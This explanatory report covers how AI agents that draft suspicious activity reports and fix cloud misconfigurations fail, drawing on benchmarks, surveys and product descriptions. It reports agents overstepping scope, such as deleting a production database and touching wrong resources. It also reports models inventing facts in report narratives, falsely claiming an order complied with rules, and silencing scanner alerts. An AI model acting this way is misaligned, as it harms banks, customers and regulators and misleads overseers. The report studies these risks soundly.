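# AI agents that file financial compliance reports and fix cloud security misconfigurations: how they fail and how to limit the damage

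## What these agents do and what they can damage

An AI agent is a language model that chooses an action, runs it through a software tool, reads the result and then chooses again. Companies now give such agents two jobs in which a wrong action can do serious damage. Financial firms use them to prepare compliance reports, the documents and data files that a firm must by law send to an authority. Cloud customers use them to fix misconfigurations, which are cloud settings that expose data or systems, such as a storage area open to the public. Because agents built for these jobs are new, much of the evidence on how they fail comes from general coding agents, laboratory tests and older automation, and it applies only in part.

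### The agent loop

These agents run in a loop with four parts. The model receives a goal and the information gathered so far, and writes the next action. Tools are programs that carry out the action, for example by searching a database or sending a command to a cloud provider. Credentials are the digital keys a tool presents to the system it acts on, and they determine which actions that system accepts. Results come back as text, which the model reads before writing the next action.

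Microsoft illustrates the cycle with its Azure SRE Agent, which looks after systems on Microsoft's Azure cloud service. At 3:47 a.m., an alarm goes off because an application is running short of memory. The agent sees in the monitoring data that memory use has climbed to 94% over two hours. It checks that nobody has recently installed new software and finds a record that a restart fixed the same problem before. It then restarts the application, or asks permission to, and checks that memory use has fallen, finding it at 42%.

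A conventional script would run the same command every time the alarm went off. The agent can restart the application one night and add capacity another, depending on what it finds. That flexibility is the selling point, but it also means that nobody has written down or tested in advance the exact action that will follow a given alarm.

The model's text changes nothing until a tool runs it through an account with permission to make the change, so the damage an agent can do depends heavily on its credentials. If an administrator lets the Azure agent's account manage a group of resources, the agent can manage everything in that group, apart from a few commands, such as deletion, that Microsoft blocks. Some agents do not have an account of their own. Help Net Security's *40% of organizations struggle to retrace AI agents’ actions* (2026) reports on a survey by Palo Alto Networks, a security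 company, which asked organisations about the agents in their software development. It found that 53% of engineers logged agents' actions under their own identities or access keys, and that 40% of organisations, including 46% of those in finance, had been unable to reconstruct what an agent did.

### Drafting, proposing and executing

How much damage an agent can do depends on whether a person reviews its decisions before they affect the system. Most products give the agent one of three degrees of autonomy: it drafts, it proposes a change for approval, or it makes the change itself.

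A drafting agent only produces text or files. *Curated Cloud Remediation Generator* (Echo6Bravo, 2026) is a tool of this kind for customers of the security company Tenable. It turns a list of misconfigurations into repair scripts for an engineer to review, and it does not act on the cloud account itself.

An agent that proposes prepares a specific change that it could carry out itself, but waits for a person's approval. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, built its DevOps Agent this way. AWS first let the agent change customers' systems in August 2026, and Takayama tested it days later (*I tried executing a mitigation plan using resource change operations*, 2026). The agent diagnosed a broken network connection, asked for approval, and added the missing route once Takayama approved. In Takayama's previous test, the agent could not restore a deleted firewall rule because AWS had left that operation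 off its list of supported actions.

An agent can also propose a change through a pull request, which asks colleagues to accept edits to shared files. In a workflow that AWS describes, an agent edits the file that defines a customer's cloud resources and opens a pull request. A deployment program applies the change only after a developer reviews and approves it.

An agent that executes changes acts first and reports afterwards. Microsoft calls this autonomous mode, as opposed to review mode, in which its Azure agent waits for approval. Users can easily choose a mode by accident because the defaults differ. Microsoft sets new agents to review mode but lists autonomous mode as the default for incident response plans and scheduled tasks, even though it recommends review mode for production incidents (trouble in live systems) and security alerts. Review mode also covers only operations on Azure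 infrastructure, and the agent sends emails and posts messages without asking. By default, the agent starts with read access only, and an administrator has to grant it permission to change anything.

### Compliance reports and who receives them

Financial firms must file many kinds of report with the authorities. One is the suspicious activity report (SAR), a confidential report of possible financial crime, which some countries call a suspicious transaction report. Firms send it to the national financial intelligence unit, an agency that collects these reports and passes leads to investigators. In the United States, this is the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), part of the Treasury. A SAR rests on judgement, and its most important part is a written account of what looked wrong and why.

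Transaction reports involve much less judgement, because a rule defines which transactions count and the firm reports them all, suspicious or not. American banks report large cash transactions to FinCEN. Investment firms in the European Union and the United Kingdom report their securities trades to market regulators, who search the data for insider dealing and manipulation.

Periodic returns are reports on the firm as a whole, due on a fixed schedule. American banks, for example, report their loans, deposits, income and capital to the federal banking regulators every quarter. Supervisors use such returns to judge whether a bank is sound.

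Most of the work on agents has focused on SARs because each one takes so long to prepare. *Agentic AI for Financial Crime Compliance* (Axelsen, Licht and Damsgaard, 2025) cites estimates of about two hours of staff time for an average report and up to 21 hours for a complex one. The researchers' prototype sorted alerts, assembled the case and drafted the report in under a minute per case. They built it with a Danish start-up and tested it on trades from an online marketplace for digital collectibles. The figure measures speed in that trial and doesn't show whether an authority would have found the reports useful.

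### Cloud settings, scanners and findings

Cloud providers such as AWS, Microsoft and Google rent out computing over the internet. Anything a customer sets up there is called a resource, such as a virtual machine, a database or a storage bucket, which is a container for files. Access roles are named sets of permissions that people and programs take on. A role might allow an accounting program to read one bucket and do nothing else. Many customers describe their resources in text files from which software then builds them, which engineers call infrastructure as code. The agent edits one of these files in AWS's pull-request workflow.

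Mistakes are common because there are so many settings. The most widespread problems in security company Intruder's 2026 index were weak access control and missing logs or alerts, which affected 80% to 98% of accounts across the three providers, according to Help Net Security's *Weak IAM affects up to 98% of cloud environments* (2026). Firms with 1,000 to 5,000 employees took an average of 35 days to fix a misconfiguration, and this delay largely explains the interest in agents.

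Customers find misconfigurations with a scanner, a program that checks their settings against a list of security rules. Each time a resource breaks a rule, the scanner produces an alert called a finding. Remediation means changing a setting to resolve the finding.

### Blast radius

The blast radius of an action is everything it can damage if it is wrong. The term also applies to a whole agent, where it means everything the agent could damage if it were faulty.

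When a scanner flags a storage bucket as publicly readable, an agent may respond by closing public access. This stops a leak if the bucket holds customer records, but if it holds the pictures for a shop's website, they disappear from every page and the shop can lose sales. The agent's permissions limit how far the damage can spread. Microsoft lets an administrator confine its agent to one resource, a group of resources or a whole subscription, which can hold many groups, and it recommends the subscription-wide setting only for development and testing.

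If an agent preparing a bank's quarterly return enters a batch of risky business loans as home mortgages, the totals still add up, but the bank appears to need less capital than it does. The error affects the supervisor's judgement of the bank and every later return that copies the classification.

### Reliance and mechanical checks

In both examples, the agent writes to a system that other people rely on without rechecking it. The supervisor treats the return as the bank's own formal statement, and the website's developers assume the bucket is as they left it.

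Both jobs also tend to end with an automated check. A form validator tests whether a report has every required field, correctly formatted dates and totals that agree. A scanner tests whether a setting satisfies a rule. The misfiled loans can pass the validator and the closed bucket will pass the scanner, because neither program tests for these errors.

Developers build checks into the agent's own loop. GitHub's *Agentic autofix for code scanning alerts in public preview* (2026) announces an agent that repairs flaws in program code, a task related to cloud remediation. The agent reruns the original scan to confirm that the alert closes, then opens a pull request for a person to review. The rerun is useful evidence that the flaw is gone, but much weaker evidence that the program still works as it should.

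Sola Security researchers Leon Goldberg and Gal Engelberg built an agent that re-grades cloud scanner findings after looking at the surrounding systems. They ran it on 9,967 findings that two commercial platforms had marked as high severity, and it changed the grade of 75.1% of them, mostly downwards (Help Net Security, *Most high-severity cloud security findings are downgraded*, 2026). About half of its verdicts relied on evidence from outside the flagged resource, such as what else connects to it. The study concerns how urgent a finding is, and it did not test any fixes. But a resource's connections also determine whether changing it will break something, and the scanner's rule does not cover them.

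According to The Tribune's *Agentic AI can cut banks’ transaction monitoring workload by up to 50%*, the consultancy McKinsey reports that agents' compliance investigation reports were more complete than analysts' when measured against predefined checklists. Completeness is useful, but a complete report can still accuse the wrong customer.

### Use in late 2026

The broadest figure for finance comes from the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026). Of the financial firms surveyed, 52% were using agents, with 29% in pilots and 23% at a more advanced stage. The share was 57% among newer financial technology firms, 45% among traditional institutions, and 28% among regulators. The survey ran between October 2025 and January 2026, according to Digital Today, so the shares have probably risen since. They cover agents for any purpose, from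 customer service to programming, so they are weak evidence about compliance reports in particular.

Evidence specific to compliance agents is older and more limited. The software company Fenergo surveyed 90 risk, compliance and technology professionals at American and British financial institutions in 2025. Six percent already used agents in compliance and 93% planned to within two years, according to Finextra's *FS firms turn to agentic AI for compliance operations*. Neither survey separates agents that draft reports from agents that submit them.

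The products show that line more clearly. FIS (2026), which supplies software to banks, put an agent for money-laundering investigations on general sale in the United States in October 2026. The agent gathers evidence and drafts the written account for a SAR, but it only makes recommendations, and an analyst must confirm before a case closes. FIS advertises that the agent cuts the time needed to write that account by more than 80%. The Paypers' *FIS AML agent built with Anthropic reaches US banks* (2026) notes that this figure is a projection by Amalgamated Bank, which helped FIS design the agent, and not a measured result. The American law firm Phelps Dunbar's *Agentic AI* (2025) likewise accepts that agents may assemble SARs but tells community banks to require human sign-off before filing. Axelsen and colleagues, whose prototype produces a report ready for submission, consider it unrealistic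 for now to replace human oversight entirely.

Cloud agents have gone further towards acting alone. In the Palo Alto Networks survey, 99% of organisations used agents for autonomous or partly autonomous actions in software development, and nearly three-quarters allowed agents to modify code, deployment settings or live systems. Only 37% enforced manual security reviews. The survey covered software development as a whole, of which remediation is a small part, but the results show how readily organisations now let agents make changes.

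Many remediation products stop at proposing a fix. AWS requires an operator to approve every change its DevOps Agent makes. The monitoring company Dynatrace has published a procedure in which software checks whether a finding affects live applications, and an engineer then directs an agent to fix it. The security company Wiz has an agent that delivers its fix as a one-click action, a handoff to a coding agent or a pull request.

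Other products make the changes themselves. Microsoft's agent does so in autonomous mode, and Microsoft lists hardening security settings across dozens of storage accounts as one of its uses. The remediation company Tamnoon sells what it calls autonomous cloud defence, in which software scores each fix as safe, risky or unsafe and sends high-risk cases to human experts. Help Net Security's *Tamnoon introduces skill-based AI orchestration for autonomous cloud defense* (2026) reports Tamnoon's claim of zero production incidents, but that is the company's own count, and the announcement does not define an incident.

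## How a compliance agent prepares a report and where errors enter

To file a suspicious activity report, a bank gathers the records, decides whether the activity is reportable, drafts the narrative (the written account of what happened), validates the form and submits it. An agent can do any of these steps, and a different kind of error tends to occur at each.

In a hypothetical case, a restaurant owner makes nine cash deposits of $9,000 to $9,900 each at an American bank over three weeks. The bank's monitoring software, which compares transactions with fixed patterns, raises an alert, and the bank hands the case to an agent.

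### When a bank must file

The Bank Secrecy Act of 1970 requires banks and many other financial firms to report suspicious activity to FinCEN. A bank must file when a transaction or group of transactions involves at least $5,000 and the bank knows, suspects or has reason to suspect any of the following, as listed in Law360's *With Precautions, AI Can Help With Suspicious Activity Filings* (2024): the money comes from crime, the customer is trying to evade a reporting rule, the transaction has no apparent lawful purpose, or someone is using the bank to commit a crime. For money services businesses, such as money-transfer companies, the threshold is $2,000.

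The restaurant owner's deposits may be an attempt to evade a reporting rule. Banks must report cash transactions that add up to more than $10,000 in a day, and breaking up a larger sum to avoid that report is an offence called structuring. FinCEN (2025), in guidance issued with the banking regulators, explains that deposits just under $10,000 do not by themselves require a suspicious activity report. A bank has to file one only if it has reason to suspect that the customer meant to evade the rule.

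The bank normally has 30 calendar days to file from the day it first detects facts that may justify a report. If it has not identified a suspect, it can take another 30 days to do so, but it must file within 60 days of first detecting those facts.

The report must also be accurate and complete. According to Law360, examiners fault firms for narratives that don't fully explain who did what, when, where and why, for leaving out connected people, and for filing late because of a backlog. An agent should help with the backlog, but it will help with the other two problems only if it works well. A bank that buys an AI tool from a vendor is still liable for the reports.

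The rules may change, though probably not on these points. In April, FinCEN (2026) proposed reforming the anti-money-laundering programmes that firms must run, so that firms can concentrate on higher-risk areas. The consultancy K2 Integrity notes that the proposal does not revise suspicious activity reporting or deal with AI tools. FinCEN has also postponed the date when investment advisers come under the reporting rules to January 1, 2028.

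### Gathering the records

The agent first collects the customer's transactions, identity documents, earlier alerts and notes of phone calls from the bank's records. *Co-Investigator AI* (Naik, Dintakurthi and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that divides this work and the later steps among several specialised agents. Software turns the raw records into structured summaries. A privacy filter then replaces names and other sensitive details with placeholders before anything goes to an outside language model. Machine-learning models estimate which kinds of crime fit the evidence, and a planning agent starts the specialists that the case needs. For example, one looks for unusual payment speed, another looks for transactions with high-risk countries, and a third searches news and sanctions lists.

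The typical error at this step is missing data. Suppose the restaurant owner also has an account in the business's name, but the agent searches only the personal one. The business account shows card sales that fit the amount of cash, so the deposits are probably ordinary takings. Without that account's records, they look suspicious.

Later checks are unlikely to catch a missing account. A validation agent in Naik and colleagues' system compares the draft with the records collected in the first step. If those records lack an account, the draft can match them and still mislead. A more useful check counts the accounts linked to the owner in the bank's customer register and compares that number with the number the agent retrieved.

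The agent can also retrieve the wrong customer, most easily when two people share a name. Comparing the name, date of birth and account number in the draft with the customer file will catch a mixture of two people, but not a complete swap, because the other person's details all agree with each other. To catch a swap, the check has to start from the account number in the original alert.

### Deciding whether to report

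At this step an agent can apply the wrong threshold. If it applies the $10,000 threshold for cash reports to suspicious activity, where the threshold is $5,000, it will dismiss a suspicious $7,000 transfer. An agent that treats every deposit near $10,000 as structuring will report many honest shopkeepers.

Old guidance causes similar mistakes. In 2000 FinCEN suggested that firms report continuing suspicious activity at least every 90 days, and many people came to believe that a firm must review the customer again after each report. FinCEN's 2025 guidance states that the law requires no such separate review. A model trained on older compliance manuals may well repeat the old reading.

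Test cases on either side of each threshold would reveal a wrong value. A better option is to have ordinary code apply the dollar amounts, so the model never has to recall them. Axelsen and colleagues reached a similar conclusion while building their prototype and moved fixed checks into rules that run before the language model.

Their study also shows how much a firm's choice of limits affects the results. Over eight weeks, the researchers went through four rounds of building and testing with the Danish start-up. They used fixed rules to score 816,227 trades in game-related digital collectibles. This produced 3,055,724 alerts, because a single trade could trigger several and the rules looked at buyer and seller separately. When the researchers applied one general risk threshold to everything, the system escalated few cases.

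That could mean that the threshold filtered out noise or that it discarded cases worth reporting. The study did not measure accuracy, so it cannot show which. The researchers walked through cases with compliance staff and compared the output with the Danish financial intelligence unit's template for a good report. In one example, the system described two accounts trading the same kind of item back and forth at about $60 to $65 a time, gave the case a risk score of 70 and declared the report ready for submission. Nobody established whether the trades were manipulation. Regulators were still assessing the system and had not formally accepted it.

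Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measured accuracy on a related task in *ReguSim*. They generated 900 artificial trading records, half of which belonged to one of five kinds of market manipulation, such as spoofing, in which a trader places large orders and cancels them to mislead others. Each model received one marked record with up to four records on either side and had to decide whether the marked one was part of the manipulation.

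The researchers compared four language models with two older methods, hand-written rules and logistic regression. Logistic regression is a simple statistical method that learns from labelled examples how much weight to give each measurement. Here it used 17 measurements taken from the same records that the language models received. In the table, precision is the share of flagged records that were manipulation, and recall is the share of manipulation that the detector flagged. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, calculated in 45 subgroups and then averaged.

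| Detector | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.6% | 70.9% | 60.6% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 61.6% | 76.7% | 62.4% |
| Claude Fable | 75.1% | 75.3% | 70.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 59.5% | 91.7% | 70.9% |
| Hand-written rules | 79.7% | 72.2% | 70.0% |
| Logistic regression | 90.4% | 90.4% | 89.2% |

The best language models only matched the hand-written rules, and logistic regression beat them by more than 18 percentage points. The comparison is somewhat uneven because logistic regression had learned from 900 labelled examples and the language models had none. Some labels also depended on details missing from the records, such as where an artificial trading period ended, and a trained method can partly learn such patterns. The result is still relevant to banks, because a bank with years of investigated cases could train a simple detector too.

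In one version of the task, account names hinted at each trader's role. Replacing those names with neutral labels, as in the table, lowered the language models' F1 scores by 8 to 18 points. A test that leaves such hints in will overstate how well an agent judges real accounts.

In practice, flags would also be wrong far more often than the table suggests, because few alerts are genuine. Nie, Liu and Wang (2025), in *AI Application in Anti-Money Laundering for Sustainable and Transparent Financial Systems*, report that traditional rule-based monitoring often produces more than 95% false alarms. Suppose that 50 of every 1,000 alerts are genuine. Judging by its scores, Claude Fable flagged about three-quarters of the manipulation and a quarter of the innocent records. At those rates it would flag about 38 genuine cases and 237 innocent ones, so only about one flag in seven would be right. This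 rough calculation uses artificial data, but it explains why a bank would not want to file reports directly from an agent's flags.

### Drafting the narrative

If the bank decides to report the restaurant owner, the agent writes the narrative. The typical error at this step is an invented detail. Naik and colleagues first gave raw case data directly to language models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3. The drafts were coherent for simple cases but unreliable for cases with several people, overlapping types of crime and long transaction histories. The models invented customer interactions and transactions even when the researchers had told them not to add information. Checking and correcting the drafts took up all the time the models had saved.

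The paper does not give the number of cases or measure how often the models invented something. The models date from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones may do better. Still, a single invented sentence can do a lot of harm in this kind of document. If the draft falsely stated that the owner told a cashier she wanted to avoid paperwork, that sentence would appear to prove her intention, which the bank's case for structuring depends on.

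In the system that Naik and colleagues then built, a validation agent checks each draft. It uses fixed rules and a language model to compare the amounts, dates, places and identities with the collected data, look for gaps between the narrative and the specialists' findings, and test whether the text makes sense. This should catch a tenth deposit that never took place. The remark to the cashier is harder to catch because no transaction record contradicts it. To notice the invention, a checker has to look for the source of each statement and find that no branch note supports this one.

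Six experienced investigators from a financial technology company rated the system's drafts from 1 to 5. The average was 3.52 for completeness and 3.06 for efficiency. The researchers divided these averages by 5 and concluded that the drafts were 70% complete and saved about 61% of the investigators' time, but nobody timed the work. The paper also doesn't give the number of drafts or any ratings of human-written reports for comparison. The results suggest that investigators found the drafts a useful starting point, but they don't show that a draft would be fit to file unedited.

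### Validating the form

The bank next runs the completed form through its validator, which looks for missing or malformed entries. The validator rejects a Social Security number with eight digits, but it accepts a nine-digit number that belongs to another customer because it has no access to records showing whose number it is. It can also confirm that the narrative box contains text, but not that the text is true.

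A program that compares the form with the bank's records can catch the wrong number. The bank needs a reviewer to read the evidence behind statements about motive. That reviewer could be another language model, an arrangement Luo and colleagues tested on trading orders in a second experiment.

In one study, language models managed simulated portfolios after being told the trading rules. The simulator blocked any order that broke a rule or that the account could not support. On average, it blocked 8.9% of GPT-6 Astra's orders, 11.5% of Claude Fable's and 18.9% of Kimi K3's, although some of the blocked orders depended on information missing from the instructions. In the clearest example, an older model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, wrote that a share had risen 15.4%, beyond the 10% daily limit, then submitted an order to sell at that price and stated that the order complied with every regulation.

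Such statements can mislead reviewers. The researchers took 256 of that model's orders, half of which the simulator had blocked, and asked four models to judge each one. Given the account, the rules and the order, Claude Fable wrongly approved 8 of the 128 blocked orders. It wrongly approved 19 when the researchers added the trading model's own explanation, and 2 when they also told it explicitly to check the order. Claude Fable did not reject a valid order in any of these versions.

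The other three models wrongly approved about 12% to 20% of the blocked orders in all three versions, and neither the explanation nor the instruction made a clear difference. The finding about explanations therefore rests on one model. It still suggests that, as a simple precaution, reviewers of compliance reports could form a view from the records before reading the drafting agent's reasons.

### Submitting the report

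Banks send finished reports through FinCEN's electronic filing system, some of them in automated batches. The system also carries cash reports and feeds the database that investigators use, according to CyberScoop's *FinCEN investigates cybersecurity incident, takes systems offline*. The typical error at this step is to record a report as filed when FinCEN has not received it.

Filing providers reported that automated batches had been failing since November 18, 2026, according to Network Security Magazine's *U.S. Treasury’s FinCEN Takes Some Systems Offline After Cyber Intrusion*. FinCEN has since disclosed an intrusion into some of its systems but has not confirmed that it caused the failures. The magazine advised banks to log failed batches so that they could send them again. An agent that marks reports as filed as soon as it sends a batch would not record these failures. The bank can catch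 this error by matching every approved report with a receipt from FinCEN, which also prevents the agent from resending reports that did arrive.

An agent could also easily get a deadline wrong, as FinCEN's response shows. The agency extended the deadline to December 30 for affected filers whose reports were due between November 18 and December 29. IBTimes UK's *US Treasury's FinCEN Investigates Unauthorised Access to Some Systems* (2026) notes that, among financial institutions, the extension covers only those that were using the batch channel on November 18, and that the duty to monitor transactions continues. If an agent applied the extension to a bank that files another way, the bank's reports would be late.

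None of the three experiments let an agent file reports unsupervised. Naik and colleagues' system sends its drafts to human editors. Axelsen and colleagues did not test their prototype in a large live operation, and they left how errors compound over long chains of steps to future work. Luo and colleagues tested trading and surveillance with artificial data, and their tests included no compliance reports. There is therefore no measured error rate for an agent that handles a case alone from alert to submission. Law360 wrote in 2024 that regulators expect compliance staff to make the decision to file.

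### Reports that nobody files

If an agent closes the restaurant owner's alert by mistake, it produces no report, so the checks on the draft and the form never run. FinCEN's database will contain nothing about her, just as it would for a customer who did nothing suspicious.

The bank keeps a copy of the report and the supporting records, so an auditor can compare them and the bank can correct a bad report later. However, the recipient may not notice the error. Axelsen and colleagues cite Danish figures for 2023, when firms submitted more than 80,000 reports and fewer than half received any follow-up.

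The law does little to expose omissions. FinCEN confirmed in 2025 that a firm does not have to document a decision not to file. *FinCEN's April 1, 2026 NPRM (Notice of Proposed Rulemaking)*, a National Law Review commentary on a proposed reward scheme for whistleblowers, argues that regulators rarely learned of failures to file because the information stayed inside institutions. Some failures eventually came to light, as in the 2024 TD Bank case.

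FinCEN acknowledges in its April proposal that no firm can detect and report every illicit transaction, and it would generally reserve significant action against banks for significant or systemic failures, according to JD Supra's *FinCEN’s Proposed AML Regime Changes Focus on Results Not Paper*. One missed report would probably not count as such a failure, but an agent closing thousands of alerts for the same wrong reason might.

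Agents could also make omissions easier to find. An analyst may close an alert with a brief note or none, but the prototype that Axelsen and colleagues built logged every action with its reasons. A bank with such a log can have a person re-examine a random sample of closed alerts. The sample has to be fairly large, because if one closed alert in 100 should have led to a report, a sample of 100 has a 37% chance of containing no such case. A sample of about 300 lowers that chance to 5%. The log covers only alerts, so it does not help when the monitoring software fails to raise one.

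### Keeping the report secret

The Bank Secrecy Act forbids a bank to disclose a SAR or any information that would reveal that one exists, to avoid warning suspects and to protect the people who file. Banks were unsure what they could still tell customers, so the regulators clarified the rule in September 2026. According to FinCEN's *Joint Statement on Suspicious Activity Report Confidentiality Considerations Regarding Communications with Customers* (2026), a bank may discuss the underlying facts with a customer, including the dates, amounts and parties of a transaction, but it may not tell her that it has filed a SAR. For example, it may ask the restaurant owner where her cash comes from and tell her that it is closing her account because of suspected fraud, even if a well-informed person could guess that a SAR exists.

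An agent can break this confidentiality rule with one sentence in an email or a customer-service chat. A model that answers customers' questions will tend to use whatever information it has, so if it has the case file, it could mention the report when a customer asks about a frozen account. National Law Review's *Federal Agencies Clarify What Banks May Tell Customers and Other Third Parties* describes liability for unauthorised disclosure as strict, which means that a bank can be liable even if it didn't mean to disclose anything.

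The information can also leak through the agent's prompts and stored data. Prompts contain the case details, so Law360 advises banks to find out where the vendor stores them, who has access, and whether the vendor uses them to train models or serve other customers. Naik and colleagues' system reduces this risk by masking sensitive details before sending text to outside models. But it also stores earlier SAR narratives to keep new ones consistent, which could carry details of one customer's report into another's.

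Checks on the report will not detect this, because the breach happens in a different document. A bank can scan outgoing messages for words such as "SAR" and "FinCEN", but a message telling the owner that the bank has passed her details to the authorities contains neither word. A filter based on meaning would catch more of these messages, and the bank can avoid most of them by keeping case files away from any agent that writes to customers.

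## How a remediation agent changes a cloud setting and where the fix goes wrong

A change to a cloud setting usually takes effect within minutes, whereas a faulty compliance report may sit in a database for months before anyone relies on it. A remediation agent can therefore do damage before its owner has read what it did. It can also close a finding without making anything safer.

The shop in the earlier example loads its website's pictures from a storage bucket. Anyone on the internet can read the bucket, and a scanner has just reported this as a finding.

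### One finding, from alert to rescan

The finding identifies the bucket and the rule it breaks, but gives the agent no information about why the bucket is public.

The agent can then read the bucket's access policy, find the code that defines the bucket, and search the logs to see who downloads from it. The logs matter most, because thousands of daily requests from the shop's own pages would show that closing the bucket will break something. But if the shop doesn't keep such logs, or the tool that fetches them fails and returns nothing, the bucket looks unused.

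*RIVA* (Abuzakuk, Crijns and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of tool failure in a Microsoft Research environment that runs small cloud applications and introduces faults into them. When one monitoring tool returned empty text without an error message, a simple agent traced 11.1% of faults to their source, down from 22.2%. The size of the effect is uncertain, because the agent's average over all types of task barely moved (28.0% to 27.3%) and the test used only one model. Splitting the work between two agents and requiring two different tools to check each fact raised the average with a broken tool to 50.0%. In the shop's case, the agent could check the logs and search the website's code for the bucket's address.

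Next, the agent writes the patch. It can send a command straight to the cloud provider or edit the infrastructure as code. The leading tool for such code is Terraform, whose files set each resource's attributes, the individual settings such as whether a disk is encrypted. If the agent makes the live bucket private but leaves the file declaring it public, the next Terraform run may make it public again. Engineers call such a mismatch configuration drift.

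Terraform can also preview a change. It checks that the file is well formed and produces a plan listing the resources it would create, change or destroy. The plan would show if an edit would delete and recreate the whole bucket. For a correct edit, it would show that public access is about to end, but not that the website depends on that access.

Previews can be hard to obtain outside a company's own systems. In *TerraProbe*, Alsaid, Nebolisa and Abbas (2026) had three language models repair Terraform files. They could produce a plan, Terraform's preview of a change, for only 38 of the 96 files that one model repaired. Many of the real-world files needed outside components that the test environment could not load.

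After any required approval, a tool applies the change with the agent's credentials and the scanner runs again. If the bucket no longer breaks the rule, the finding closes and the agent stops. The fix can go wrong in five ways, and the rescan detects only some of them.

| Failure | What might happen to the shop | Does the finding stay open? |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong attribute | The agent turns on encryption, and the bucket stays public | Yes |
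| Wrong resource | The agent closes another bucket with a similar name | Yes, but it does not show the harm to the other bucket |
| Scope too broad | The agent blocks public access to every bucket in the account | No |
| Broken service | The agent closes the right bucket, and the website loses its pictures | No |
| Silenced alert | The agent adds an exception, so the scanner skips the bucket | No |

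### Changing the wrong attribute

In *IaC-Guard-V*, independent researcher Lokesh Chauhan (2026) tested how often language models repair such files correctly. The test used 70 faulty files, each breaking a different rule of the scanner Checkov. Fifty were Terraform files and 20 were for Kubernetes, a system that runs applications across many machines. Three models each tried to repair every file by three methods, for a total of 630 runs.

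Each repair had to pass three gates. The syntax gate checked that Checkov could read the file, the resolution gate checked that the original finding was gone, and the regression gate checked that no new finding had appeared. Chauhan also measured how much of the file the model had rewritten, but did not fail a repair for being too long.

One of the Terraform files defines a template that AWS uses to start virtual machines, and it broke a rule that requires encrypted disks. The prompt named the rule, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 instead turned off the setting that gives each machine a public internet address. The edit looks like a security improvement, and a hurried reviewer might well accept it. The edited file passed the syntax gate because it was still valid, but it failed the resolution gate because the disks were still unencrypted. Chauhan's program sent the scanner's result back to the model,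 which added the missing encryption setting on its second attempt.

The wrong edit could also have cut customers off from any machine that relied on its public address. If the model had made both changes at once, the repair would have passed all three gates.

The next table shows the share of the 50 Terraform files that passed every gate. In the plain method, the model received the file and a general request to fix the security problem. In the detailed method, it also received the rule and the affected resource, and had to answer in a fixed data format. The feedback method began with the detailed prompt and allowed up to two more attempts, each with the scanner's results from the previous attempt.

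| Model | Plain, one attempt | Detailed, one attempt | With feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 46% | 34% | 92% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 44% | 32% | 68% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 50% | 42% | 70% |

Every Terraform repair passed the syntax check, so passing it is almost no evidence that a repair is correct. Kubernetes files were much easier to repair, and both Claude models repaired all 20 with every method.

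Surprisingly, the models did worse when given more information. Chauhan suggests that the data format caused errors and that naming one resource led the models to overlook others in the file with the same fault. The second problem partly reflects how the test counts success. The resolution gate checks the whole file, so a model that correctly repairs the named resource still fails if a neighbouring one breaks the same rule. Chauhan found two files where this made it impossible for the test to recognise a sound repair. The one-attempt scores may therefore understate how often the models repaired the named resource.

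Feedback helped most with public exposure, the category that includes the shop's bucket. Across the three models, the pass rate on files in this category rose from 17% with the plain method to 94% with feedback, but there were only six such files.

These figures do not carry over directly to a live cloud account. Chauhan took the files from Checkov's own test suite, which consists of short examples written to trigger a rule. Files in real projects are longer, which can greatly affect results. Firouzi, Bhatt and Ghafari (2026), in *Can Developers rely on LLMs for Secure IaC Development?*, asked the older model GPT-4o to find security weaknesses rather than repair them. It found 80% of the weaknesses in short snippets from a programming forum but only 42% in complete files from real projects. A more detailed prompt closed much of the gap.

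Checkov was also the only tool that scored the repairs, and it supplied the feedback, so the models could see which checks had failed and try again. The 92% score measures only whether the repairs passed Checkov. Chauhan deployed none of the repairs, and no gate tests whether the repaired system still works. Newer models have since replaced the ones tested and may need fewer attempts.

### Acting on the wrong resource or too many

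An agent can choose the right kind of change and make it in the wrong place. In the PocketOS incident, for example, an agent working on a test environment reportedly deleted a company's production database. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces UnderSpecBench, a benchmark that measures how often vague instructions lead to such mistakes.

The benchmark has 69 families of routine operations tasks, such as deleting an old code branch, restarting a test service or shortening how long a system keeps its logs. The researchers based each family on a documented incident, a known software flaw or a tool's documented behaviour. They wrote one fully explicit instruction per family and derived 31 variants from it, which gives 2,208 prompts.

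The prompts vary in intent, target and blast radius. Intent has four levels, from a plainly stated action to a request that leaves the agent to work out whether the user wants it to act now. Target also has four, from a unique name to a phrase such as "the old one" that fits several objects. Blast radius has two levels, with the same operation affecting either a contained system or a shared production system where a mistake spreads and nobody can undo it. The files, tools and correct action stay the same across prompts, so any change in behaviour comes from the wording.

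The researchers ran the agent programs Claude Code, Codex and OpenCode with three models, Claude Haiku 4.5, Codex-5.1-mini and DeepSeek V4, in five combinations. The agents worked in sealed containers with a mix of real and imitation tools, and could run any command without approval. A program then compared the system before and after, and recorded a violation if the agent had touched the wrong object or done more than the task required.

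In the study, agents violated at least one of these boundaries in 55.8% to 67.8% of the runs in which they acted. The abstract omits this qualification. For example, Codex with Codex-5.1-mini completed the task safely in 15.5% of all runs and overstepped in 32.6%, so it acted in 48.1%. Dividing 32.6 by 48.1 gives 67.8%. As a share of all runs, violations ranged from 27.0% to 46.3% across the five combinations. In the runs where they didn't act, the agents asked a question, refused, or stopped after some analysis.

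Vagueness about the target did the most harm. When the instruction named a unique object, 67.9% of the runs in which the agent acted were safe, and the agent touched a wrong object in 9.6%. With the vaguest references, 8.6% were safe and 75.1% touched a wrong object. The agents usually acted on something nearby that fitted the description. Vagueness about the intended action did less harm, lowering the safe share from 50.9% to 29.4%, because an agent that knows the object can often work out what the user wants done to it.

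A scanner's finding normally identifies its resource exactly, so a remediation agent working from one should be less likely to change the wrong resource than an agent that an engineer has told to "clean up the old public buckets".

Naming the exact target doesn't reliably keep a fix narrow. Even when the instruction identified a unique object, agents exceeded the proper scope in 31.4% of the runs in which they acted. This can easily happen in Terraform projects, where several buckets often share one template and editing it changes all of them. AWS also has a single setting that blocks public access to every bucket in an account. Turning it on would resolve the shop's finding but might cut off a dozen other websites.

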